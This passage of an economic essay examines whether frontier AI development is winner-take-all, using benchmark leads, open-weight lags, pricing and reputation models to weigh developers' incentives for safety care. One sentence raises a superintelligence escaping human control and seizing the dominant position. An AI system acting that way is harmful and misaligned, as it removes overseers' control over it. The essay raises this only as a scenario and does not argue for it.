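The longer a follower waits, the less computing power it needs to match the leader's model. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, puts the yearly factor at between 16 and 60 for developers catching up with existing models. At these rates, a follower could match the leader's model after three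 months with roughly 64% to 36% of the computing power the leader used, and after a year with a sixth to a sixtieth.

These figures are the cost of matching an old model, and by then the leader may have a better one. A faster takeoff would also widen the gap that followers have to close. But a follower would not have to repeat all the leader's spending to stay in the race.

Competitors often discover each other's ideas independently because they read the same published research and have similar tools. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and by March 2025 Google DeepMind had a model that scored higher on Epoch AI's index than the version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December. People who change jobs also take with them an understanding of what worked and what failed, even if they bring no documents. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example. A company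 that replaced most of its researchers with AI would have fewer people who could leave with its secrets.

Rivals can also train their own models on the answers of the leader's model, a method called distillation. The leader could prevent this by keeping its best model for internal research, but it would then give up the sales that were supposed to lock in customers and pay for more chips. It may be able to afford that for three months, but several years would be much harder to finance.

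Theft would be even faster, because a trained model is a file of numbers, and a spy who copied it would obtain in a day what the leader had spent months building. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. The thief would still need enough computing power to run the model, and a leader could use its AI to improve its security. Part of Anthropic's lead is also information that could leak, since the company feared that the evidence it withheld from METR's public report could speed up its rivals.

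An agreement between developers could also erase a lead. Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that each company stop at "common limits" on capability until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough to continue. A leader that stopped at such a limit would give other developers time to catch up.

### Suppliers and governments

Even a developer that stayed ahead might have to share the proceeds with its suppliers. Most developers depend on a few companies for chips and data centres, and some of those companies compete with them. Google, for example, sells computing power to Anthropic. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing power than the hundreds of billions of dollars' worth it has already agreed to buy. Suppliers can raise their prices when a developer is most eager to expand, and they can also sell to its rivals. Long fixed-price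 contracts would protect a leader against price rises and might leave less capacity for everyone else.

Manidis and Roberts (2026), in *The Commanding Heights*, argue that lasting wealth from AI will go to whoever controls the points people must pass through to use it. They expect new frontier models to become commodities within months. They note that Gutenberg became insolvent after developing the printing press and that the great railway fortunes went to people who never built a locomotive. These examples show that inventors often lose out, but printing presses and locomotives could not improve themselves. If a model could design its own successor and replace much of what other companies do, its owner might not need to share as much of the wealth with them.

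Manidis and Roberts predict that the United States and China will control their leading AI companies without formally nationalising them, and reserve some of the most capable systems for government use. A country could then keep a decisive lead while the company that built the systems received little more than an ordinary contractor. Company leaders who expected this would put a lower value on the prize, V, unless they cared about national power for its own sake. But if they also expected the government to favour whichever company arrived first, intervention would make winning more attractive.

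Rendall and colleagues also raise the possibility that a superintelligence might escape human control and take the dominant position itself. Its developer would then have no lead, despite arriving first.

### How much of the value would the company keep?

Judging by history, inventors are unlikely to capture most of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in American business captured about 2.2% of the total social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Customers received most of the rest, largely through lower prices. Innovators started with about 7% of the gains, and competition eroded their profits by roughly 20% a year.

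A lasting lead would stop competition from eroding the winner's profits, but on Nordhaus's figures that alone would raise innovators' share of the value they create only from 2.2% to 7%. To keep more, the winner would also need to charge customers much closer to what AI was worth to them. A company that controlled the only AGI might manage that, although customers could use older systems instead and governments might limit its prices.

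Even a small share of the value AGI creates could be a very large prize. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year. Suppose AGI permanently raises it by $10 trillion a year. At the usual discount factor of 0.9, that increase is worth $100 trillion today, and 2.2% of it is $2.2 trillion. In the main worked example, a prize of $456bn was enough to outweigh a $5bn reputational rent. If one company received the whole $2.2 trillion, its prize would be almost five times as large as needed.

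Nordhaus's share belongs to all innovators together, however. If close followers also earn large profits, a developer gains less by finishing first, and the condition for staying careful becomes

δ(1 − h)R ≥ c + δhΔg

where the prize gap, g, replaces V. If the first company got 30% of the innovators' $2.2 trillion and a close follower got 20%, the gap would be $220bn. The developer in the example would then do better to protect its reputation.

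That result depends on the size of the gains. If AGI doubled world output, the innovators' 2.2% would be worth about $22 trillion, and the same ten-point difference between the first and second companies' shares would be worth $2.2 trillion. The gap would stay below $456bn only if the first company's share exceeded the second's by no more than about two percentage points.

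## Has the market for frontier AI been winner-take-all so far?

Nobody can measure the prize gap for transformative AI yet, but we can examine the results of a smaller contest, the race to release better language models since OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023. If that race had been winner-take-all, the company with the best model would have attracted and kept most customers, and its rivals would have declined.

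### Who has had the best model?

OpenAI began 2025 in first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By September 2026 the leading company had changed five times, according to figures from Epoch AI:

| New leader | Date | Model | Lead over the previous best | Time in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 points | 16 days |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | o3 | 2.4 points | 7 months |
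| Google | 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 points | 23 days |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.0 points | 6 months |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 0.8 points | At least 12 weeks |

These leads are small. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, the largest lead equaled about ten weeks of progress and the smallest about three. The uncertainty ranges of the old and new leaders overlap every time, so some of the changes in leader may not be real.

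The lead on this index changed five times in twenty months, but OpenAI held it for about 80% of that time, and each of Google's turns lasted less than a month. Only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have had the top model on the index since GPT-4.

Anthropic did better on a second index, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* ranked Claude Opus 5 first. Anthropic also led on 27 October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead the next day, but Anthropic regained it within three weeks with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the new GPT-6.2 Astra about three points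 behind Fable 5.2.

The order also depends on the choice of tests. The October index averages nine of them, and five companies each had a model that came first on at least one. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese startup Moonshot, led a test of computer work done through typed commands, although its overall score was only 46. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, ahead of Fable 5.2, but judged Astra bad at software engineering. A customer who wants the best model for a particular job may therefore prefer a different one from the model at the top of the table.

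### How far behind are the others?

At the start of September 2026, two companies were well ahead on Epoch AI's index and six were close together behind them. The last column converts points into time at 14 points a year:

| Company | Best model | Points behind Claude Fable 5 | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.8 | 3 weeks |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 5.2 | 4 months |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5.4 | 5 months |
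| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 6.1 | 5 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 6.3 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7.3 | 6 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 7.3 | 6 months |

Looking at a single date can be misleading. Google, for example, had released only smaller models since February, but less than two months later it had the top model on Artificial Analysis's index.

The most closely watched followers are the makers of *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of running it. The lag between the best closed model and the best open-weight one is therefore a rough guide to how long a developer can charge extra for a new capability.

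*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open-weight and closed models by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

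A lag measured this way grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in November. The lags of earlier models at release show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

Epoch AI's averages are similar. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by three months, or about 7 points. For the period since January 2026, it put the lag at four months and 8 points. Chinese models, open and closed, trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months. Epoch AI found that every frontier model in those years was American.

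Followers have also needed much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one eleventh of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months later and scored less than two points lower. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but the difference in computation is about what one would expect if the amount needed to catch up falls as quickly as the studies of algorithmic progress suggest.

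### Do public tests flatter the followers?

Developers can tune their models to public tests or accidentally train on the answers. *How far behind are open models* finds that open-weight models lag by about four to six months on nine public tests and eight to ten months on eight private ones.

When Artificial Analysis made private material 60% of its index in October, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Even 12 points understated the gap, because the open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which nobody could download yet. The best models whose weights were available scored 32, which put them 26 points behind the leader and below Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model.

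Followers did especially badly on a test in which AI agents carry out scientific research tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed 63% of the tasks and Kimi K3.1 Pro 34%, while the best model with downloadable weights passed 13%. The winner-take-all argument depends on AI doing research, and a follower that has nearly caught up in ordinary office work may still be far behind in this skill, the one most likely to extend a lead. The gap is also wider than average in computer security, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026.

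A single average may hide a cycle in which a leading developer makes an advance and moves ahead, and others then work out how to copy it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras that each began this way: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks. It finds that, on tests suited to each era, open-weight models caught up in half the time they had taken in the era before.

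That is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that the lag grew slightly. Cloutier and colleagues timed how long followers took to match the first closed model of an era, while Epoch AI compared followers with whichever closed model was best at the time. A leader that keeps improving can stay four months ahead even if followers copy its original breakthrough faster than before.

All these measures use models that the public can buy. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic had an equally good model two months before Fable 5.1's release, Kimi's true lag on 3 December would have been about five months. Customers can't buy a private model, so the public lag is the right one for studying market competition, but the private lag matters more for a race to automate research.

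### Cheap intelligence and expensive models

AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a typical word. A model that thinks for longer uses more tokens, so Artificial Analysis also works out what an average task on its index costs. The figures for late 2026 show a large fall in the price of a given level of performance, but the best model has become more expensive:

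| Model, at its highest effort setting | Measured | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27 October | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27 October | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 27 October | 55 | $1.27 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | 57 | About $0.94 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 65 | $26.54 |

In October, a customer who wanted a score of 57 had to pay about $6 a task. Three weeks later it cost less than $1, because OpenAI had released a cheaper model that matched its own flagship. A company that expected to keep its customers whatever it charged would have less reason to do this.

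Over the same period, the cost of using the top-ranked model rose from about $10 a task to more than $26, continuing a pattern. *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut one of its charges by 75%.

A higher cost per task doesn't necessarily mean a higher profit. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* shows that the model generated 275 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 73 million for a typical model, and took an average of 44 minutes per task. It cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra cost the same, after OpenAI priced it 20% below its predecessor. The two best models in the world therefore sold at the same price per token, as close competitors' products often do.

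Those prices were still four times the median. One reason may be a shortage of computing power. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, even though the largest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4. Prices can stay high in a competitive market while supply is short, so these prices don't prove that Anthropic or OpenAI has lasting market power.

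Another reason is that some customers will pay a great deal for a slightly better answer. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that Fable 5.2's eight-point lead over GPT-6.2 Sol means eight more successes in every hundred tasks. Fable 5.2 costs about $26 more per task, so it is worth buying when a success is worth more than about $320. Few emails are worth that much, but many legal questions and engineering problems are. Kan and colleagues expect the share of jobs that justify the best model to keep shrinking.

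The market may therefore be splitting. Buyers can choose on price when many models can do the work, and a company gains little there by having been first. The leader can still charge more for the hardest work until its closest rival catches up, which has usually taken weeks or a few months.

### How easily do customers switch?

In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), the economist Andrey Fradkin used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many companies' models. New models gained users quickly, but their usage levelled off within weeks. Some took most of their users from competitors, while others mainly attracted new demand, and apps commonly used several models at once. Fradkin concluded that models differ enough for their makers to keep some power over prices. OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch models more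 often than a bank that has spent a year building one company's model into its systems.

Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 suggests that large customers switch providers too. Mowshowitz writes that the company struggled relative to OpenAI. Users disliked several of its Opus models, some worried about how long it kept their data when they used Fable, and OpenAI's Astra impressed people. Seasonal effects may also have contributed. If this account is right, a few disappointing releases were enough to affect a market leader's growth within three months.

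Open-weight models have gained business as well. Cloutier and colleagues think people did little valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, despite the attention it received in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. They report that Fireworks, a company that runs such models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in the summer of 2026. That was twice the volume OpenAI had handled for software developers at the end of March. The comparison excludes ChatGPT and OpenAI's growth since March, and a token from an open-weight model usually brings in much less money.

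In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies large and small were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which the companies found cheap, effective and easy to customise. According to the news site The Record, their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs consider this a security risk and want to keep such models out of federal contract work, so they had a reason to emphasise how widely the models were being adopted. Companies on their list may still be paying OpenAI or Anthropic for harder tasks.

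The chairs also warned that removing the Chinese models later would take years. If so, customers find it much easier to add a supplier than to drop one. This would help new competitors enter the market, but also protect companies that were already part of their customers' systems.

### Who earns the money?

Revenue is more concentrated than capability. Cloutier and colleagues say the market was until recently a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic, and put Anthropic's sales at more than $65bn a year, which fits with its third-quarter revenue of about $17bn. Exact market shares are hard to calculate, partly because Google earns money from its models through search, advertising and cloud computing as well as by selling access to them.

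Two companies have most of the revenue, which is far from one company having nearly all of it. The difference between coming first and second is a fifth of the market if two firms split it 60–40, and the whole market if the second firm gets nothing. Anthropic's sales grew by 45% in the quarter when Mowshowitz thought it was losing ground to OpenAI. In a winner-take-all market, a company losing ground would be shrinking.

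Growth like this may not last. When demand rises faster than companies can meet it, customers the leader can't serve go to its competitors, so almost every competent supplier grows. A better test of whether the market is winner-take-all will come when it stops expanding and companies can grow only by taking customers from each other.

Being one of the two leaders has so far brought enormous revenue but only modest profits, and much of the money has gone to companies that supply chips and data centres. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's operations and investments brought in $3.9bn more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, and that its adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter. Without the adjustments, it made an operating loss that quarter because of its short-term purchases of computing power.

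Joining the leaders is also becoming very expensive. A newcomer without funding or computing contracts comparable to Anthropic's could still build a good model a few months after the leaders, as the Chinese companies have done. But serving as many customers, or paying for the experiments that lead to the next advance, would be much harder.

### What might the market become?

Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, argues that the structure of the market is not settled and that it depends on two questions: how interchangeable models become, and how much money it takes to build a competitive one. Together they give four possible futures:

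| | Competitive models are cheap to build | Competitive models are expensive to build |
|---|---|---|
| **Models are interchangeable** | "Generic AI": many companies catch up, and the makers of applications benefit | "Brent Crude AI": a few giants sell nearly identical models, as oil companies sell crude |
| **Models differ** | "Specialized Frontiers": different companies lead in different fields | "Big AI": each generation needs more computing power, data and capital, and a few companies stay ahead |

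Gahntz thinks only the Big AI scenario would justify what investors have been paying for shares in the leading developers. Suppliers of chips and computing power do well in all four scenarios.

The evidence from 2026 best fits the right-hand column of Gahntz's four scenarios. Models at the previous generation's standard increasingly look like commodities, while the newest ones still differ enough to command a higher price. Even the Big AI scenario is an oligopoly, in which several companies share the profits. None of the four scenarios has a single winner, although they concern ordinary competition and don't depend on a company reaching AGI.

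A financial crash could reduce the number of competitors. *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) warns that a bust like the railway busts could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. A developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts would be in serious trouble if its sales stopped growing. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could fall back on profits from their other businesses and buy what was left of that developer.

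Consolidation of this kind would make the market more concentrated without rewarding the fastest company. The survivors would be the companies with the most cash or the fewest debts when funding ran out. A leader who expected a bust would have a reason to spend carefully, and much less reason to cut corners on safety to gain a few weeks' lead. The exception would be a leader who thought investors would rescue only the company with the best model.

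### Was the 2023 forecast right?

Anthropic's 2023 pitch to investors predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. Nobody can fully test this prediction until 2027 or later, but if it is correct, the leaders should have been pulling away by the end of 2026.

On most measures, the market for frontier AI has not been winner-take-all so far. The best open-weight model was about three months behind the frontier in December 2026, much as in October 2025. Google fell behind and then caught up. Followers lag further on private tests, by eight to ten months, but a well-funded company could still hope to close that gap.

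The forecast looks better as a prediction about which companies would be in the leading group. OpenAI and Anthropic each led Epoch AI's index at some point in 2024, Google first led it in March 2025, and no other company has led it since. xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, came closest. In July 2025 its Grok 4 scored 0.6 points below the best model on the index, a gap equal to about two weeks of progress. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI used more than seven times as much computation to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored three points higher. By August 2026 xAI was more than five months behind.

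So a newcomer with enough money could almost reach the front within about two years, but it couldn't stay there. That is bad news for a small company hoping to break in, but it doesn't support the stronger belief that the leaders' advantage is self-reinforcing, since xAI ended up about as far behind them as several other companies already were.

### How much can competition before AGI prove?

People who expect a winner-take-all race usually claim that the first company to pass some threshold, such as fully automating its own research, will then leave everyone else behind. They don't usually claim that today's chatbot market has one winner, so they could be right even if several companies compete closely until one passes that threshold.

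Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the first company past the threshold will take most of the value. They might put the probability of close competition so far at 95% if the race is perpetual, and at 80% if a decisive threshold exists but no company has reached it yet. By Bayes' rule, seeing close competition lowers their estimate only from 30% to about 27%. These numbers are illustrative, but almost any reasonable ones give a small change, because close competition so far is likely under both theories.

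Earlier advances are slightly more informative. Each of the three eras that Cloutier and colleagues describe began with a breakthrough that put one developer ahead, and each time the others caught up. Anyone who thinks automated research will be different has to explain why its methods would be harder to copy. They can answer that neither early scaling nor reasoning models could automate the invention of their successors. But the record at least shows that a large advance isn't enough by itself to keep a developer ahead.

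Better evidence would come from measuring how long followers take to match the leader as AI does more of the research. The gap in test scores is a poor guide because it can widen while the time lag stays the same.

Suppose a follower is three months behind when the leader doubles its pace. If the follower keeps its old pace, it will be about seven and a half months behind after one year and more than a year behind after two. If it also doubles its pace when it reaches the same point, it will stay three months behind. Evidence of a widening lag would change the estimate much more than today's rankings do. If a widening lag were 70% likely in a winner-take-all race and 10% likely in a perpetual one, seeing it would raise the probability of a winner-take-all race from 27% to about 72%, and not seeing it would lower that probability to about 11%.

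It may be too early to apply this test, because the frontier as a whole may not have sped up yet. The best scores on Epoch AI's index rose at a steady rate up to June 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled since October 2025, but part of that acceleration may have come from catching up with OpenAI. The best open-weight model is still about three months behind the best closed one, but if the frontier has not sped up, that gap doesn't show whether followers can keep up when it does.

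The most useful lags to track would be on private tests of research ability, where followers are weakest and any runaway lead should appear first. Outsiders would need to know both when developers finish their best models and when they release them. A company that had automated its research might reserve its strongest system for its own use and continue selling something only slightly better than its competitors' products. Its real lead would then grow without showing up in the public rankings.

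Comparing companies' computing power would help distinguish a runaway lead from an ordinary one. If a follower with as many chips as the leader still fell further behind each month, that would be strong evidence that being first was enough to stay first. If only poorer companies fell behind, the advantage would come from money and hardware, and a rival as rich as Google might still catch up.

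## Does lasting competition restore the incentive to protect a reputation?

If the market continues much as it has since 2023, the first developer to reach transformative AI will earn more than its competitors but will not drive them out of business. Those competitors will still have customers who want to know whom they can trust. In the earlier calculation, by contrast, one winner takes V and all reputational rents stop. If rents continue, the prize has to be larger to outweigh the value of a reputation. But competition can also destroy the rents that make a reputation worth protecting.

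### If business continues after someone arrives

Suppose the rent R and the saving c both continue unchanged after arrival. A careful developer then earns R every year forever, worth R/(1 − δ). A developer that cuts corners earns R only this year, before the public finds out, but saves c every year, for a total of R + c/(1 − δ). Before counting any prize, care is therefore worth (δR − c)/(1 − δ) more than cutting corners.

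The prize is now the gap g. Every developer gets at least what a follower gets, so that part cancels out. Cutting corners raises the chance of collecting g by Δ, and the race ends with probability h each year, which makes the extra chance worth δhΔg/(1 − δ(1 − h)) today. The developer stays careful if

(δR − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ δhΔg/(1 − δ(1 − h))

With the usual rent of $5bn, saving of $2bn and discount factor of 0.9, the left side is $25bn. If h is 10% and Δ is five percentage points, each dollar of the gap adds about 2.4 cents to the right side. The break-even gap is therefore about $1,056bn, compared with $456bn when rents stopped at arrival.

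Continuing rents raise the break-even figure by the same $600bn whatever the chance of arrival, but that is a much larger proportional increase when leaders think arrival is close:

| Chance that the race ends each year | Break-even prize if rents stop | Break-even gap if rents continue |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2.7 trillion | $3.3 trillion |
| 10% | $456bn | $1,056bn |
| 30% | $85bn | $685bn |
| 50% | $11bn | $611bn |

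If rents stop when AGI arrives, a developer that expects AGI soon has almost nothing left to protect. If rents continue, the break-even gap stays above $550bn even when AGI is certain to arrive next year. Short timelines therefore weaken the incentive to protect a reputation mainly when leaders also believe that AGI will end ordinary business.

A smaller gap between the first company's share and a follower's further strengthens the incentive to protect a reputation. In the earlier example, innovators shared $2.2 trillion of the gains from AGI. With continuing rents, cutting corners would be profitable only if the first company's share exceeded a follower's by more than 48 percentage points, compared with 21 without them.

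Trust might be worth more after AGI arrives than before, because buyers who hand more of their work to AI have more to lose from a careless supplier. But it might be worth less if AI becomes good enough at inspecting other AI that buyers no longer need to rely on a company's past conduct. The break-even gap would be about $2.1 trillion if the rent doubled when AGI arrived, and about $556 billion if it halved.

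### How competition can destroy the rent

Commoditization, in which products become so interchangeable that buyers choose on price, shrinks the gap but can also shrink the rent, R. If R falls from $5bn to $2.5bn, the break-even gap falls from $1,056bn to about $106bn. Competition that halves the rent therefore has to shrink the gap by about 90% to keep the incentive as strong as before. If R falls to $2bn, below the minimum of about $2.2bn found earlier, the developer cuts corners even with no prize.

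Klein and Leffler thought that well-informed customers could keep sellers honest by paying a premium. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, shows how competition for customers can remove that premium. Suppose careful work costs $10 more per unit than careless work. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a steady number of customers, a firm needs a premium of about $1.11 per unit to stay honest. Suppose one firm then drops its premium for a year to attract its rivals' customers. Buyers can still believe its promise of quality, because its temptation to cheat depends on the profits it expects later, not on today's price. But every firm can do the same, so none can count on earning the premium later.

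The price cut works only if the new customers stay. If they will leave next year, the firm makes more by cheating them now, so sensible buyers won't believe its promise. Easy switching therefore partly protects the premium from price cuts. But it also lets a firm's sales surge briefly, and cheating is most profitable during a surge. Kranton's formula implies that a firm whose sales can reach twice their average needs twice the premium, or $2.22 in the example.

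Both effects matter for AI, where switching suppliers can be very easy. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, Doctorow (2026) recalls asking makers of AI gadgets at a trade show what they would do if their chatbot supplier raised its prices. They all said they could switch with a click.

### Why a moderate amount of competition may work best

Too little competition can also weaken the incentive to protect a reputation, because customers who distrust a monopolist have nowhere else to go. Bar-Isaac (2004), in *Imperfect competition and commitment*, examines a firm that can secretly lower its quality for one year, after which customers never trust it again. In one example, the firm can keep its promise of high quality if it has between 3 and 23 rivals, but not with fewer or more.

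With no rivals, cheating raises the firm's profit by about 4% for a year and lowers it by about 3.5% in each later year. With ten rivals, both figures are about 15%. With fifty, the gain is 63% and the yearly loss is 53%. Rivals increase the loss from cheating because disappointed customers can go elsewhere. But they also push profits down until the money saved by cheating is large relative to what an honest firm earns.

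The firm in the example is so impatient that all its later losses together count for about as much as one year's loss today. A more patient firm could keep its promise over a wider range. Bar-Isaac also assumes at first that the rivals never cheat. When every firm can cheat, the examples with a middle range include a further benefit from high quality, such as pride in the work or a better reputation for the firm's other products. Google and Microsoft might have such a benefit, since a scandal over their AI could hurt sales of their other products.

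So reputation probably works best when suppliers differ enough to earn rents but none can take everything. Where those limits lie depends on how companies compete. *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers* (Wolitzky, 2026) models a market where prices are fixed and buyers see only a noisy signal of each seller's quality. More sellers always help in this market, provided the signals are informative enough for any trade to happen. A seller that lowers its quality is less likely to look like the best of ten than the best of two, so it gains less from lowering quality. Buyers can therefore be more trusting, and with enough sellers quality rises too.

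Fixed prices explain much of the disagreement with Kranton, because they prevent rivals from competing away the profit on each sale. AI developers can change their prices at any time, but some buyers with fixed budgets may behave more like the buyers in Wolitzky's model. This kind of competition would encourage a developer to reduce false answers, but not to look for dangerous faults that buyers cannot see.

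*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot. As the businesses' products become more alike, their own spending on safety first falls, because they have less profit to protect, and then rises, because a cost advantage wins more customers from close competitors. This is nearly the opposite of a middle range where competition most encourages safety. The businesses don't need a premium to give them a reason to invest in safety, since they pay for their own accidents. The model covers everyday problems such as toxic language or bad advice and leaves out catastrophic risks, for which a company might never pay the full cost.

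### Which kind of market would protect a reputation?

Gahntz's four scenarios would give developers very different reasons to protect a reputation. The rents below are assumptions, chosen to show how the incentive might vary:

| Scenario | Assumed yearly rent from trust | Break-even gap |
|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | $2bn | None: care fails without a prize |
| Brent Crude AI | $2.5bn | $106bn |
| Specialized Frontiers | $4bn | $676bn |
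| Big AI | $8bn | $2.2 trillion |

Gahntz compares models in the Generic AI scenario to medicines whose patents have expired. Many companies can make such models, so being first is worth little, but so is being the developer buyers trust most. The companies that build applications would earn more of the money and might have more reason to protect their reputations. How careful a developer was would then depend mainly on the law and on what those companies demanded.

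In the Brent Crude scenario, a few giants sell almost identical models. They might make large profits because few others could afford to compete, but those profits are not reputational rent if an untrusted giant would earn them too. Reputation would matter mainly where governments decided who could operate, or where large buyers refused to deal with a careless supplier.

Specialized Frontiers falls most clearly in the middle range. Companies would keep an advantage in particular fields through their own data and close ties with customers, so a hospital might pay more for a medical model with a good record. Success in medicine wouldn't give a developer control of law or engineering, so the prize gap could stay small while the rents remained worth protecting.

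Big AI offers the largest rents, but it could also have the largest gap between the leader and its rivals. Each generation of models costs more than the last, so the first company to reach one might use its profits to pay for the next and pull further ahead. Concern for its reputation could restrain that company for years, then stop restraining it once its leaders thought the decisive generation was close. The market in 2026 looked most like Brent Crude AI and Big AI, not the scenario most favorable to reputation.

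### Do fast followers help?

Followers that match a leader within months reduce the profit from being first, which should help restore the ordinary incentive to protect a reputation. But they can also increase how much a developer loses by being careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

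The cost of a delay depends on how rivals catch up. Suppose a new model earns an extra $500m a month until a rival matches it, and the rival is three months behind. If the rival is working independently, a month of extra testing cuts the leader's period of higher profits from three months to two, which costs it $500m. If the rival can start copying only when the model goes on sale, for example by training on the model's answers, the leader still gets three months of higher profits, and the delay costs it only about $13m because the money arrives a month later.

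If independent followers raised the yearly saving from cutting corners from $2bn to $3bn, the break-even gap would fall from $1,056bn to $633bn. The followers would then strengthen the incentive to be careful only if they also shrank the actual gap by more than 40%. A market with many followers also has many companies that are behind, and Fernández Domingos and Han found weak evidence that people take more risks in that position.

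Followers can benefit from safety research that the leader paid for, which may make them more careful. A developer with a rent of $2bn has no reason to spend $2bn a year on care. But if it can halve that cost by copying the leader's methods, it stays careful for any gap up to about $338bn.

The leader, however, has less reason to pay for research that its rivals will use to compete with it. Tsoy finds a related problem between a provider and its customers. The provider's safety work benefits every business that uses its model, but it recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates, so it may invest too little. It invests more when it has more bargaining power, and commoditization would reduce that power. It also invests less when it charges by the token, as AI companies usually do, than when it charges for a subscription.

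A trailing developer can copy a safety test in weeks, but it needs years to build a record of keeping its promises. A leading developer that wants to stand out may therefore gain more from visible restraint than from publishing research.

### Can trust set a supplier apart?

When several models can do the same work, trust may be one of the few remaining reasons to choose one supplier over another. Rolfes told Morningstar that a failure does more damage when an AI system has more autonomy and access to real systems, and that such failures could make business customers lose trust in Anthropic. If so, the extra profit from a good reputation might grow even as models become more alike in capability.

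Consider a company that would lose $50m in a serious AI failure. If it believes that a trusted supplier makes such a failure less likely by 0.1 percentage points a year, it should be willing to pay up to $50,000 a year more for that supplier's model, even if it doesn't think the model is more capable. A hundred thousand such customers would produce a rent of up to $5bn a year.

Trust can also affect the terms of a sale. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to demand extra contractual protections. A supplier that loses its reputation may have to bear the cost of guarantees that a trusted one can avoid.

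But the extra profit from a safety reputation depends on trusted developers being scarce. If five developers offer equally capable models and buyers trust them all, competition will push the extra they can charge for safety towards the cost of being careful. A developer caught neglecting safety would still lose its customers, but it would lose little profit. A careful company can therefore profit from its rivals' poor reputations, and may lose some of that profit when the rest of the industry improves.

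Customers can also reduce their need to trust a developer. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to trust the developer with its data, though it still has to worry about faults hidden in the model. Trust is therefore more likely to stay valuable where buyers can't protect themselves, provided they know enough about the danger to pay for a safer supplier.

### When leaders are wrong about the prize

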